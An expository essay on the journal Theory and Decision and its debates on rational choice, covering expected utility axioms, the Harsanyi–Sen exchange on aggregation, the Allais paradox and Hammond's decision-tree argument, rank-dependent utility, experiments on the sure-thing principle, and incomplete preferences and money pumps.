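# The journal Theory and Decision and its debates on rational choice

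## What the journal is and what it publishes

*Theory and Decision* is a peer-reviewed journal about how individuals and groups make decisions, and how they would make them if they were rational. Most of its articles fall under decision theory (choice by a single agent), game theory (choice by several agents whose outcomes depend on one another's choices) or social choice theory (ways of combining many people's preferences into one decision).

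D. Reidel, of Dordrecht in the Netherlands, published the first issue in October 1970, according to the library record *Theory and decision*. Kluwer took over in 1988 and Springer in 2004, according to Heidelberg University Library's catalogue entry *Theory and decision*. Reidel advertised the new journal in 1970 in the front pages of *Philosophy*, which Cambridge University Press has put online. The advertisement gave the journal's subtitle as "An International Journal for Philosophy and Methodology of the Social Sciences" and named four editors: Gerald Eberlein in Berlin, Werner Kroeber-Riel in Saarland, Werner Leinfellner in Nebraska and Alex Michalos in Pittsburgh. The 29 consulting editors included the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, the linguist Noam Chomsky, the psychologist Jean Piaget and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, a founder of game theory.

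The advertisement's statement of aims hardly mentions decisions. The editors wanted to bring logic and the philosophy of science to bear on economics and the social sciences by examining their "presuppositions, axiomatizations, and structures". But the journal published decision theory from the start, and its first issue included Menges's *On subjective probability and related problems* (1970). The subtitle later changed to reflect this and is now "An International Journal for Multidisciplinary Advances in Decision Science".

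Reidel planned one volume a year, but the journal now publishes two. EconPapers lists Mohammed Abdellaoui as the journal's current editor. He marked the hundredth volume with a two-page editorial in the June 2026 issue.

Theory and Decision covers many disciplines because, according to its *Aims and scope*, their research on decisions has stayed separate. It names psychology, management science, economics, game theory, statistics, operations research, artificial intelligence, cognitive science and analytical philosophy. The editors favour formal, mathematical treatments where these add insight, and give special attention to experiments. The June 2026 issue, as listed on IDEAS, an online index of economics research, gives a fair idea of what the journal publishes. Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse presented new evidence on the force of a well-known axiom of rational choice. Virochan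 Pandit and Joseph Cutrone simulated the fairness of voting systems, Tobias Hiller applied a concept from game theory to the risk of investment portfolios, and Yukihiko Funaki and colleagues ran an experiment on how three people form coalitions. The previous issue was about health and included several papers on vaccination.

### Expected utility theory and its four axioms

The same few concepts recur in nearly all of this work. A *prospect* is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. A ticket that pays €100 if a coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise, is a prospect. So is €50 for certain, which has a single outcome with probability 1.

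*Utility* is a number that stands for how much the agent values an outcome. Expected utility theory is the theory that a rational agent ranks prospects by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. For a prospect P with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, that average is

EU(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Suppose an agent assigns utility 0 to €0, 0.7 to €50 and 1 to €100. A certain €50 then has an expected utility of 0.7, while a ticket with a 50% chance of €100 and a 50% chance of nothing has 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The agent therefore prefers the certain €50, although both options pay €50 on average.

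Where do the numbers come from? In the 1940s Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann showed that they can come from the agent's preferences alone. If those preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all prospects just as the agent does. In the usual modern version there are four:

- **Completeness.** Of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Where it does neither, it has a *preferential gap*.
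- **Transitivity.** An agent that prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. The same goes for indifference.
- **Independence.** Mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, at the same probability, does not change which the agent prefers.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some mixture of A and C that it finds exactly as good as B.

Continuity makes it possible to measure utility. If €100 has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, the utility of €50 is the lowest chance of €100 that the agent would accept in its place. If that chance is 70 percent, €50 has utility 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer, but the relative size of the gaps in utility between outcomes is not.

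Independence gives the formula its plain additive shape. Take both prospects from the example and mix each, half and half, with a certainty of nothing. The sure €50 turns into a 50 percent chance of €50, with expected utility 0.35. The ticket turns into a 25 percent chance of €100, with expected utility 0.25. The order has not changed, and under the formula it never can. If λ is the probability of keeping the original prospect and C is the third one,

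EU(λA + (1 − λ)C) − EU(λB + (1 − λ)C) = λ[EU(A) − EU(B)],

so C drops out of the comparison.

The four axioms don't restrict what an agent may want. The forum post *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* suggests that "consistent" might be a better word than "rational" for what they require. Whether consistency requires all four is a separate question.

### Choices made in stages

Many arguments about the axioms involve decisions that take several steps. A *decision tree* is a diagram of such a decision, showing the points where the agent chooses and the points where chance determines what happens next. The mixed prospects above form a simple tree that starts with a coin toss. On tails the agent gets nothing and the tree ends. On heads the agent chooses between €50 and the ticket.

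Before the toss, the agent can plan what to do if the coin lands heads. Planning to take the money gives a 50 percent chance of €50, and planning to take the ticket gives a 25 percent chance of €100. *Dynamic consistency* means following the original plan at each later stage. An agent that plans to take the ticket but takes the €50 after seeing heads is dynamically inconsistent.

A *money pump* is a series of trades, each allowed by the agent's preferences, that leaves the agent with something worse than it could have kept. In the standard example, the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, it pays a euro to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It ends up with A again, three euros poorer. Philosophers use such pumps to argue that rationality requires transitivity or some other axiom. A common reply is that an agent that foresaw the whole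 series would refuse the first trade. The journal published a special issue on such problems of dynamic choice in October 2026.

### Harsanyi, Sen and the sum of utilities

The axioms describe one agent, but the economist John Harsanyi applied them to a whole society, which was unusual in the early 1950s. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, the best-known result of social choice theory, is most naturally read as being about alternatives that involve no uncertainty, as Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out. Harsanyi instead used von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk to build a *social welfare function*, a rule that gives each state of society a number for how good it is.

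Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 has two premises. Each individual's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and so do society's. And if every individual is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent too. It follows that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = a₁V₁ + a₂V₂ + … + aₙVₙ.

If the rule must also treat everyone alike, the weights are equal.

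By the second premise, W can depend only on the individuals' expected utilities. Each of those utilities is an average over outcomes, and so is W. In a half-and-half mixture of two prospects, each individual's expected utility is therefore midway between its values for the two prospects, and so is W. Only a linear function behaves this way for all mixtures. A rule that multiplied the utilities together or subtracted a penalty for inequality would not.

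The usual objection is that independence does not hold for societies. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces one line of criticism from Peter Diamond in 1967 to a book by Amartya Sen in 1970. In outline, Diamond's case has two people with equal claims to one indivisible good. Society is indifferent about who gets it. By independence, it must also be indifferent between giving the good to the first person outright and tossing a coin, since the toss only mixes two equally good outcomes. But the toss gives both people a chance, and many people think that matters.

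Harsanyi replied in *Theory and Decision* in 1975. The 1974 working-paper version, *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, is subtitled "Do welfare economists have a special exemption from Bayesian rationality?" Harsanyi argued that they do not, and that people who act on behalf of others should, if anything, meet higher standards of rationality than they do in their private affairs. In his view, anyone who thinks that summing utilities gives too little weight to inequality should reject the premise that ties society's preferences to those of individuals, rather than the rationality axioms. He thought this a poor choice, because it would often put equality ahead of humanitarian concern.

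Harsanyi also criticised Sen for deducting from social welfare when utilities are unequal. A gambler may sensibly care about the spread of possible winnings as well as their average, but utility already includes the gambler's attitude to risk, so it makes no sense to penalise the spread of utilities as well. Harsanyi thought Sen's deduction for inequality repeated this mistake.

Sen replied in the journal a year later with *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), which began with the axioms. Granting that society should meet a higher standard of rationality, he asked whether independence is a higher standard than a rule that takes the fairness of the procedure into account. Harsanyi's remark about acting for others does not settle that question. Sen added that continuity has well-known difficulties, and that a complete ranking of all social lotteries is "a fairly demanding requirement".

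The more damaging argument assumes that all the axioms hold. It is a conversation about two people, 1 and 2, and two states of society, x and y. One speaker assigns numbers to how well off each person is in each state, then gives a second set, the von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities or "V-values", which represent that speaker's choices between lotteries over being one person or the other.

| Position | Welfare | V-value |
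|---|---|---|
| Person 2 in y | 10 | 10 |
| Person 2 in x | 5 | 7 |
| Person 1 in x | 2 | 4 |
| Person 1 in y | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum for x** | **7** | **11** |
| **Sum for y** | **10** | **10** |

The speaker recommends x, the more equal state, even though y has more total welfare in the first column. Harsanyi's theorem requires this recommendation when the V-values in the second column are summed. The columns can differ because they measure different things. Person 1's welfare of 2 in x is a fifth of the way from the worst position to the best. A V-value of 4 means that the speaker finds that position as good as a 40 percent chance of the best position and a 60 percent chance of the worst. The first two units of welfare add 4 to the V-value, the next three add 3, and the last five add only 3. The V-values therefore already include the speaker's concern for the worse off before they are summed.

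So social welfare can be both a linear function of V-values and a non-linear function of welfare. Accused of penalising unequal utilities, Sen denied ever having proposed a non-linear function of V-values and called the idea grotesque. To that extent, the two were not really disagreeing. But Harsanyi wanted the theorem to support utilitarianism, the moral view that the best state is the one with the most total welfare, and for that the V-values have to measure welfare. The axioms don't guarantee that they do, so Sen seems to be right on this point.

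The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that a powerful AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. The post argues that equality is good only because people are averse to risk, which their utility functions already account for. But a person's utility function describes which gambles that person would take, not how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain, which is the question that matters to someone who cares about equality.

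Economists have since tried to connect the theorem to utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) start from a utilitarian ranking of options that involve no risk, and assume that it extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies the theorem's conditions. The theorem's sum is then a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. This restores the theorem's relevance to utilitarianism, but the speaker in Sen's dialogue, who ranks x above y even though x has less total welfare, would not accept the initial utilitarian ranking.

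The rest of Sen's article is about the opposite extreme, though giving up the sum does not require adopting it. The philosopher John Rawls had proposed judging a society by its worst-off member. A refined version, called *leximin*, breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. Sen looked for the assumptions behind it. One is a principle of equity for two people: if they disagree about which of two states is better, and one of them is worse off than the other in both, then the state that the worse-off person prefers is at least as good. Another is that people who are as well off in one state as in the other should not influence the ranking.

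Each sounds mild, but together they have a strong consequence. Suppose there are three people, with person 1 worst off and person 3 best off whatever happens. Person 1 prefers x, and the other two prefer y. In a third state, z, person 2 fares as in y, person 3 fares as in x, and person 1 fares better than in y but worse than in x. Person 3 fares the same in x and z, so the equity principle favours person 1, and x is at least as good as z. Person 2 fares the same in z and y, so z is likewise at least as good as y. By transitivity, x is at least as good as y, against the interests of two people out of three. Adding people one at a time gives the same result for a community of any size. Sen doubted that this makes sense for a billion people, but still considered the two-person principle a fair objection to utilitarianism.

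### Voting and artificial intelligence

The journal's closest links with artificial intelligence as a discipline are also in social choice. Its February 2026 issue, "Supporting Decisions: Theory and Computation", edited by Ali Ozkes and Remzi Sanver, honours Jérôme Lang, who works on decision-making in both AI and economics. The issue's publication coincided with a workshop in Paris on 30 January (Université Paris Dauphine-PSL, *Workshop in Honour of Jérôme Lang*, 2026). In one paper, Grzegorz Gawron and Piotr Faliszewski search for films using voting rules that elect several winners. Another, by Piotr Skowron and colleagues, is about participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money.

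In the opening article, *Jérôme Lang's contributions at the interface of economic theory with artificial intelligence*, Endriss and Maudet (2026) review Lang's own work and credit it with shaping computational social choice, the field that studies collective decisions with the tools of computer science. They trace much of his work to the basic question of how to model an individual's preferences and what the answer means for designing algorithms that help people decide.

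A vote in a town of three residents shows why the model matters. They are deciding whether to build a pool and whether to build a tennis court. The first resident wants only the pool, the second wants only the court, and both think that building the pool and the court together would be the worst outcome, perhaps because of the cost. The third wants both projects. If they vote on each project separately, each passes two to one, and the town builds both, which is the outcome two of the three residents like least.

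Separate ballots fail here because a resident's opinion of the pool depends on what happens to the court. Having residents rank every combination of projects would avoid this problem, and two projects give only four combinations. But ten give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million. A usable method needs a compact way for people to state preferences that depend on each other, and an algorithm that can find a good outcome from them in reasonable time. Economists have long studied which voting rules are fair, while computer scientists are used to asking how to write preferences down compactly and how long the computation takes.

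Language models do not appear in any title in the issues IDEAS lists from November 2023 to December 2026. But the journal has published work on games in which the players are computer programs that can read one another's code.

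## Must rational choices satisfy the independence axiom?

Sen doubted that independence holds for societies. The best-known reason to doubt that it holds for individuals is a pair of choices devised by the French economist Maurice Allais in the early 1950s. The philosophers Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, present them as lotteries with 100 tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
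|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| **B** | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| **C** | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| **D** | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

People choose between A and B, and then between C and D. A is $1 million for certain, while B is a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. C is an 11 percent chance of $1 million, and D is a 10 percent chance of $5 million. Many people choose A and D. They won't risk a certain $1 million for a chance at $5 million, but when they will probably win nothing anyway, they accept a slightly lower chance of winning for a much bigger prize.

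This pattern violates independence. Look only at tickets 1 to 11. A and C pay a million on all of them, while B and D amount to a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. A and B mix the sure million and this eleven-ticket gamble with an 89 percent chance of a million. C and D mix the same two things with an 89 percent chance of nothing. By independence, anyone who prefers A to B must prefer C to D. No choice of utilities gets around this, because

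EU(A) − EU(B) = 0.11u($1M) − 0.10u($5M) − 0.01u($0) = EU(C) − EU(D).

Allais presented such choices to the statistician Leonard Savage at a Paris symposium in May 1952, and Savage's answers violated a principle of his own theory. On reflection, Savage decided that he had made a mistake. He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who adds a $93.85 radio because the total seems hardly any higher, though he would never spend that much on a radio if he already owned the car.

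Allais did not think Savage's first choices were a mistake. Mongin (2019) stresses in *The Allais paradox* that Allais meant the example as an argument about the "rational man", not about how real people behave.

### Hammond's argument from decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond gave a more systematic defence of Savage's side in *Theory and Decision* in 1988, in "Consequentialist foundations for expected utility". He looked for a rule that tells an agent which options are acceptable at every choice point of every decision tree. The rule may accept several options, but it must always accept at least one. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, published a plain-language summary of the paper, written by an AI model, which Hammond called very good. There are four main assumptions:

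- *Consequentialism*: if two trees make the same consequences available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, however differently the trees are shaped.
- *Subtree consistency*: at any choice point, the agent chooses as it would if the remaining part of the tree were the whole tree.
- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule covers every finite tree that anyone could build from the consequences.
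- *Continuity*: a small change in the probabilities can't suddenly make an acceptable option unacceptable.

The first three are enough to give a consistent ranking. Suppose an agent takes x over y, y over z, and z over x. When all three are available, the rule must accept at least one of them. Could it be x? Consider a tree in which the agent either takes y at once or moves on to a choice between x and z. If it moves on, it takes z, by subtree consistency, so x never comes out of this tree. By consequentialism, x is then unacceptable in every tree that offers the same three options. A tree that pairs y with x at the second step rules out y, and one that pairs z with y rules out z. Nothing acceptable remains, so the rule can't allow such a cycle. (Whether the argument also establishes completeness is a separate question.)

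The argument for independence compares two decision trees. In the first, chance moves first: with probability 1 − λ the agent gets prospect R, and otherwise it chooses between P and Q. By subtree consistency, it makes this choice as it would if P and Q were its only options from the start. In the second tree, the agent chooses at the start between the mixtures λP + (1 − λ)R and λQ + (1 − λ)R. Both trees offer the same two mixtures, so by consequentialism the agent must select the same one in each. It therefore prefers P to Q exactly when it prefers the mixture containing P to the mixture containing Q.

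The probability λ has to be above zero. If a branch cannot occur, the choice made on it doesn't affect the consequences, so every option there would be acceptable. By subtree consistency, every option would then be acceptable everywhere.

With continuity, the ranking follows expected utility. Without it, an agent could refuse even a tiny extra risk of death, no matter how much money it was offered, and still satisfy the other three assumptions. Hammond's trees also allow events with unknown probabilities. For these he added a fifth assumption, that if the state of the world makes no difference to what the agent receives, it should make no difference to what the agent chooses. With some technical conditions, the agent then behaves as if it had assigned probabilities to the events.

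To apply this to the Allais choices, suppose the agent first learns whether the winning ticket is one of tickets 12 to 100. Those tickets pay $1 million in the "million tree" and nothing in the "zero tree". The agent has no choice to make on that 89 percent branch, but on the other it chooses between $1 million for certain and the eleven-ticket gamble. This choice is identical in both trees, so by subtree consistency the agent must make it the same way. Taking the million amounts to A in the million tree and C in the zero tree, while gambling amounts to B and D. By consequentialism, the agent must choose the same way when it makes each decision in one step, which rules out choosing both A and D.

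An agent that dislikes regret could choose A and D without violating independence. In Hammond's framework, anything that ought to affect a decision belongs in the description of its consequences, so winning nothing after turning down a certain million could be a worse consequence than simply winning nothing. But this defence doesn't work for the trees. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that an agent that has reached the remaining choice can secure a million in either tree, so it has the same regret to avoid in both.

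Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates the argument using a different kind of regret. A rational agent avoids consequences that it could have known in advance it would have reason to regret, like the price of Savage's radio. Someone who chooses a good gamble and loses has had bad luck but has not made a mistake. Hammond concludes, as in 1988, that preferences like those in the Allais choices are irrational.

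### Resolute choice and the timing of information

An agent that prefers A and D has several ways to deal with the trees. Suppose it would take the sure million if it reached the remaining choice. This causes no problem in the million tree, but in the zero tree the agent starts out preferring D, which requires gambling at that choice.

A *myopic* agent plans to gamble and then takes the million, which is dynamically inconsistent. A *sophisticated* agent predicts that it will take the million and plans accordingly. A *resolute* agent plans to gamble and does so, even though it would take the million if it faced only the rest of the tree. Resolute agents therefore give up subtree consistency. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book.

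Bradley and Stefánsson defend the Allais preferences, but they reject resolute choice in this case because the agent seems to have no reason to gamble once it knows that the winning ticket is among the first eleven. The 89 percent branch is now only something that might have happened. If the agent chose A to be safe from ending up with nothing, it has that same opportunity now. Resolute choice still has an obvious appeal, since people often do well by sticking to plans.

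Instead, they give up the part of consequentialism they call *Reduction*, which requires an agent to value a plan in a tree exactly as it values the one-step option with the same outcomes and probabilities. Their agent chooses D over C when it must decide before the draw, but in the zero tree it plans from the start to take the million. This is consistent because when the agent chooses in the tree, it will know that it can have the million.

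A sophisticated agent that keeps Reduction would rank D above C, foresee that it will end up with C, and pay to choose before the draw. This is odd, because the agent would be paying to choose with less information. Giving up Reduction removes the oddity, because the agent no longer regards the plan that leads to C as worse.

The trees alone cannot settle whether it is rational for the timing of information to matter in this way, because Hammond's consequentialism excludes this possibility by assumption. The argument shows that someone who prefers A and D must reject one of the assumptions, and each is about as controversial as independence.

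### Fairness and what happened earlier

The case against subtree consistency is stronger when the agent cares about fairness. In the journal's October 2026 issue, Bradley and Stefánsson extend Diamond's example to three people. A decision-maker can give a good to R outright, or toss a coin to decide between B and G. Whoever wins the toss bears its small cost. Someone who cares about chances may still prefer the toss, because it gives two people a chance instead of one.

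But suppose B wins the toss. If only the future matters, the decision-maker should now give the good to R, because R would get all of it and B would get slightly less. A sophisticated decision-maker would foresee this and never toss the coin. In practice, people often toss coins to settle such things and then abide by the result.

Bradley and Stefánsson explain this by giving chances their own value, which doesn't rise in proportion to their probability. If a half-chance of the good is worth 0.6 of the good, then two half-chances are worth 1.2, and the toss is better than giving the good to R as long as the toss has only a small downside. The decision-maker gave those chances before the coin landed, and would take them back by switching to R. Following through is therefore the best choice even after the toss, but the reason comes from an earlier part of the decision tree.

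This also answers the old puzzle of why, if a toss is fair, one should not toss again once the coin has favoured B. Tossing again would give B an overall chance of only one quarter, and G three quarters.

A defender of Hammond can reply that the chances belong in the consequences. "B receives the good after a fair toss" would then be a different consequence from "B receives the good", and the decision-maker would satisfy all the assumptions. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that this works formally, though they doubt that it fits the idea behind the assumption. I think the reply weakens independence, because the more of an option's history its consequences include, the fewer choices the axiom rules out. The reply is also not much help with the Allais choices, since the tickets that weren't drawn involved no promise to anyone.

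### Buchak's rank-dependent alternative

If independence fails, what should replace it? The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory in which the weight of an outcome depends on how it ranks among the others. To value a prospect, list its outcomes from worst (x₁) to best (xₙ). Start with the utility of the worst, then add each improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

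V = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. If r(p) = p, this is just expected utility. A cautious agent gives less weight to improvements that it may not get, for example with r(p) = p². Suppose that nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility 2. The Allais options then have these values:

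| Option | Expected utility | Rank-dependent value, with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **B** | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| **C** | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| **D** | 0.20 | 0.020 |

With the same utilities, the expected-utility agent chooses B and D, while the cautious agent chooses A and D. The economist John Quiggin introduced a theory of this form in 1982 to describe how people actually choose. Buchak argues that such choices can be rational.

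In *A unified treatment of risk and ambiguity within a rank-dependent framework* (2025), Buchak extends the theory to ambiguity, where the agent doesn't know the probabilities. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but also rather bet on "black or green" than on "red or green". No ordinary probabilities fit both choices. In Buchak's theory, the agent assigns "as-if" probabilities, which need not be additive when events are ambiguous, then applies r to them. The theory can therefore separate an agent's attitude to ambiguity from its attitude to known risks. *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* (2025) gives different axioms for a model of this kind and traces the idea to 1995 work by Amos Tversky and Craig Fox.

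Hammond's trees are still a problem for the cautious agent in the table. At the remaining choice, the sure million is worth 1 and the eleven-ticket gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so the agent gambles. In the million tree, this conflicts with its initial preference for A. The result also counts against Bradley and Stefánsson's claim that anyone whose Allais preferences come from aversion to risk would take the million in both trees.

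A rank-dependent agent can expect its preferences to change when it learns that some tickets have been ruled out, because this changes how the remaining outcomes rank, and its valuations depend on those ranks. So it too can give up Reduction or keep to its plan. Buchak's theory makes the Allais preferences precise, but anyone who defends them must still answer Hammond's argument.

### What people choose after hearing the arguments

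Since the assumptions are in dispute, some researchers have asked whether people still violate independence after hearing the case for it. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this in 1974 with 29 people and imaginary prizes, and violations remained the most common pattern. Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse repeated the test with real money in "Who accepts Savage's axiom now?", published in *Theory and Decision* in 2024. They tested Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which is closely related to independence. Under this principle, tickets on which two options pay the same should not affect the choice between them.

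The 147 participants, recruited at the University of Osnabrück, made 30 choices online, including two that formed an Allais pair. Each participant then saw their own answers to that pair and an argument against them. Those who had violated the principle read a case for Savage's position, and those who had respected it read a case for Allais's. The instructions said there were no right or wrong answers. Participants then made the two choices again and were paid for one of their 32 choices, selected at random.

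| First choices | Respected the principle afterwards | Violated it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Respected the principle (87 people)** | 54 | 33 |
| **Violated it (60 people)** | 32 | 28 |

Almost half of the participants switched sides, but the number of violators rose only from 60 to 61. At first, about as many people showed the reverse of Allais's pattern as the pattern itself. Afterwards, 50 showed Allais's pattern and only 11 showed the reverse.

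Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais was right and that violating the principle can be reasonable. They find his argument more persuasive because 31 people moved from respecting the principle to Allais's pattern and only 16 moved the other way. But more people read Allais's argument, which persuaded 31 of its 87 readers (36 percent), while Savage's persuaded 32 of 60 (53 percent). Half of the people Savage's argument persuaded had started from the reverse pattern, for which nobody has a good argument, so I'd call the two arguments about equally persuasive.

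Some people may have switched just to go along with the experimenters. Kruse's doctoral research counts against this, because participants who read both arguments were about as likely to switch as those who read only the opposing one.

In their 2024 paper, Humphrey and Kruse promised a follow-up on the *common ratio effect*, another pattern discovered by Allais. Many people prefer a sure prize to a larger but risky one, then reverse their preference when both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. The sequel, on "the Allais paradoxes", appeared in June 2026. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) write in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that participants in both studies often stood by choices that violate the principle.

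Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2022. They first asked people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, and 83 percent chose the sure-thing principle. Three quarters of these people then violated it. When they saw the conflict, 34 percent changed their choices and only 16 percent dropped the rule, so Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that most violations are mistakes.

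Herweg and colleagues changed this design in several ways. For instance, they let everyone revise their answers, including people who had not endorsed the rule. Under one rule they tested, which closely matches the Allais choices, if two lotteries share a payoff with the same probability, replacing that payoff in both should not change which lottery a person prefers. Of the violations of this rule that they could clearly classify, 91 percent were intentional. When they counted only people who had endorsed the rule at the start, the figure fell to 62.5 percent. Much of the disagreement between the studies may therefore come from which participants the researchers count.

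Experiments like these don't directly show what rationality requires, since people can reject a sound argument or accept a bad one. The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed a definition that would make them decisive, on which behaviour is irrational for a person if they would want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. On that definition, rationality requires some people to satisfy independence but not others. But someone who misunderstood the analysis and kept their choices would also count as rational. Hammond thinks Gilboa should ask whether people will regret the consequences of their choices, rather than whether they regret following an axiom.

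The experiments are still useful evidence because they test Savage's belief that people who violate the principle would correct themselves on reflection, as he had done. Many do, but a good number don't, and some people who initially agree with Savage change their minds after hearing the opposing arguments.

### Agents that cannot foresee the whole tree

Hammond's 1988 argument is about agents that know every branch of the decision tree they face. Real agents rarely do, and Hammond takes up this limitation in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (2026). He considers "enlivened" trees, which grow over time in ways the agent can't fully model. A condensed version of the paper appeared in the same October 2026 issue as Bradley and Stefánsson's paper.

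The idea draws on the economist Joseph Schumpeter's account of entrepreneurs and on George Shackle's concept of "potential surprise". An entrepreneur may create an option that nobody had considered. Hammond regards this as a more severe limitation than a wrong model or an unforeseen contingency. The agent has to cut off its decision tree somewhere and put its own evaluations at the ends, where the 1988 theory had known consequences. A chess player similarly looks a few moves ahead and judges the resulting positions without playing out every game.

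This changes what the agent can be blamed for. In the 2022 paper, Hammond had already excluded consequences that an agent could not have predicted because its model omitted them. An agent that abandons its plan when a new option appears is not necessarily inconsistent, because it never had a plan for the larger decision tree.

The Allais choices, by contrast, have only a few possible outcomes, and the agent knows all of them and their probabilities from the start. So someone who prefers A and D can't appeal to an unforeseen branch, and still has to reject one of Hammond's original assumptions.

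## Must a rational agent be able to rank every pair of options?

In the Allais choices, people know which option they prefer, but some decisions are harder. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist and thinks neither career better than the other. A slightly higher or lower salary at the law firm would not change this judgment.

The person prefers the legal career (A) to the same career with slightly lower pay (A−), but has a preferential gap between the musical career (B) and each of the legal careers. This differs from indifference, because someone indifferent between A and B would choose B over A−.

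The gap can lead to a loss in two steps:

1. The person has A and can swap it for B. Since they don't prefer A to B, they may accept.
2. They now have B and can swap it for A−. They don't prefer B to A− either, so again they may accept.

They end up with A−, although they could have kept A.

The person can avoid this by following a simple rule of never taking anything worse than an option they have already turned down. At step 2 they have turned down A, which is better than A−, so they must keep B. Following the rule never requires them to act against their preferences, because they have no preference between B and A−. Much of the debate about completeness concerns whether a rational agent can follow a rule like this one.

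### Is it really a gap?

The *small improvement argument* is the usual way to show that the person has a gap between the careers and isn't just indifferent. If they were indifferent between A− and B, then A should be better than B, because A is better than A−. But A isn't better than B, so they weren't indifferent.

Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) point out in *Small amendment arguments* that the argument has a hidden premise. It works exactly when the agent's preferences satisfy one part of transitivity: if X is preferred to Y, and the agent is indifferent between Y and Z, then X is preferred to Z. Similar arguments use a small worsening, or a change that makes no difference, and each needs its own part of transitivity. In one example, a music lover enjoys two Bob Dylan concerts equally and has no preference between the first concert and a performance of *Tristan und Isolde*, but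 prefers the second concert to the opera. This shows a gap in the music lover's preferences only if indifference is transitive.

Indifference may not be transitive. Someone who can't taste a difference of one gram of sugar may be indifferent between 10 and 11 grams, and between 11 and 12, but prefer 12 to 10. Their preferences are still complete, because they can compare every pair.

But completeness doesn't protect the sugar drinker from loss, since they may swap 12 grams for 11 and then 11 for 10. Van Hees and colleagues conclude that small improvements may be a problem for rational choice only if the agent's preferences are complete. They rely on a condition called *Suzumura consistency*, which forbids any chain in which each option is at least as good as the next but the last is better than the first. The sugar drinker has such a chain, from 10 grams to 11 to 12. The person choosing a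 career has no such chain, because when there is a gap, neither option is "at least as good" as the other.

*A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) proposes a rule for choosing, called strong maximality, and shows that it always permits some option if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. If the preferences are also transitive, the rule forbids an option only when the agent prefers another available option.

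Van Hees and colleagues add that Suzumura consistency rules out money pumps. It does rule out pumps in which the agent finds each trade at least as good as not trading, but it does not prevent the one in the career example, where the trades are between options the agent does not rank.

### Peterson's weak money pump

In *Theory and Decision* in 2015, the philosopher Martin Peterson used this kind of loss to object to *prospectism*, a rule that Caspar Hare had proposed in 2010 for agents with incomplete preferences. The rule permits an option if it comes out best on at least one "coherent completion", a complete ranking that keeps all the agent's existing preferences and fills in the gaps.

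Prospectism permits the first swap because some completions rank B above A, and the second because others rank A− above B. Peterson's version adds a third swap, in which the agent pays a little to get A back and so ends up with what it started with, minus the money. Peterson called the pump *weak* because nothing forces the agent to make the first two swaps. He still thought that a theory of rationality should not permit a series of choices that the agent knows will end in a sure loss, and he suggested that the whole search for rules for incomplete preferences might be misguided.

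Kim Kaivanto replied in the journal in 2017. Prospectism goes wrong, on this account, because it lets the agent use one completion for the first trade and another for the next. Kaivanto has all the completions vote instead. With three options and no ties there are three of them, and each can give two points to its best option, one to the next and none to the last:

| Completion, best option first | A | B | A− |
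|---|---|---|---|
| **A, B, A−** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **B, A, A−** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **A, A−, B** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **5** | **3** | **1** |

The agent now ranks A above B and B above A−, so it refuses both losing swaps. Kaivanto also argues that A is more likely than not to have higher utility than B. Whenever A− falls between A and B, A must be above B, and in the remaining cases either is equally likely to be higher.

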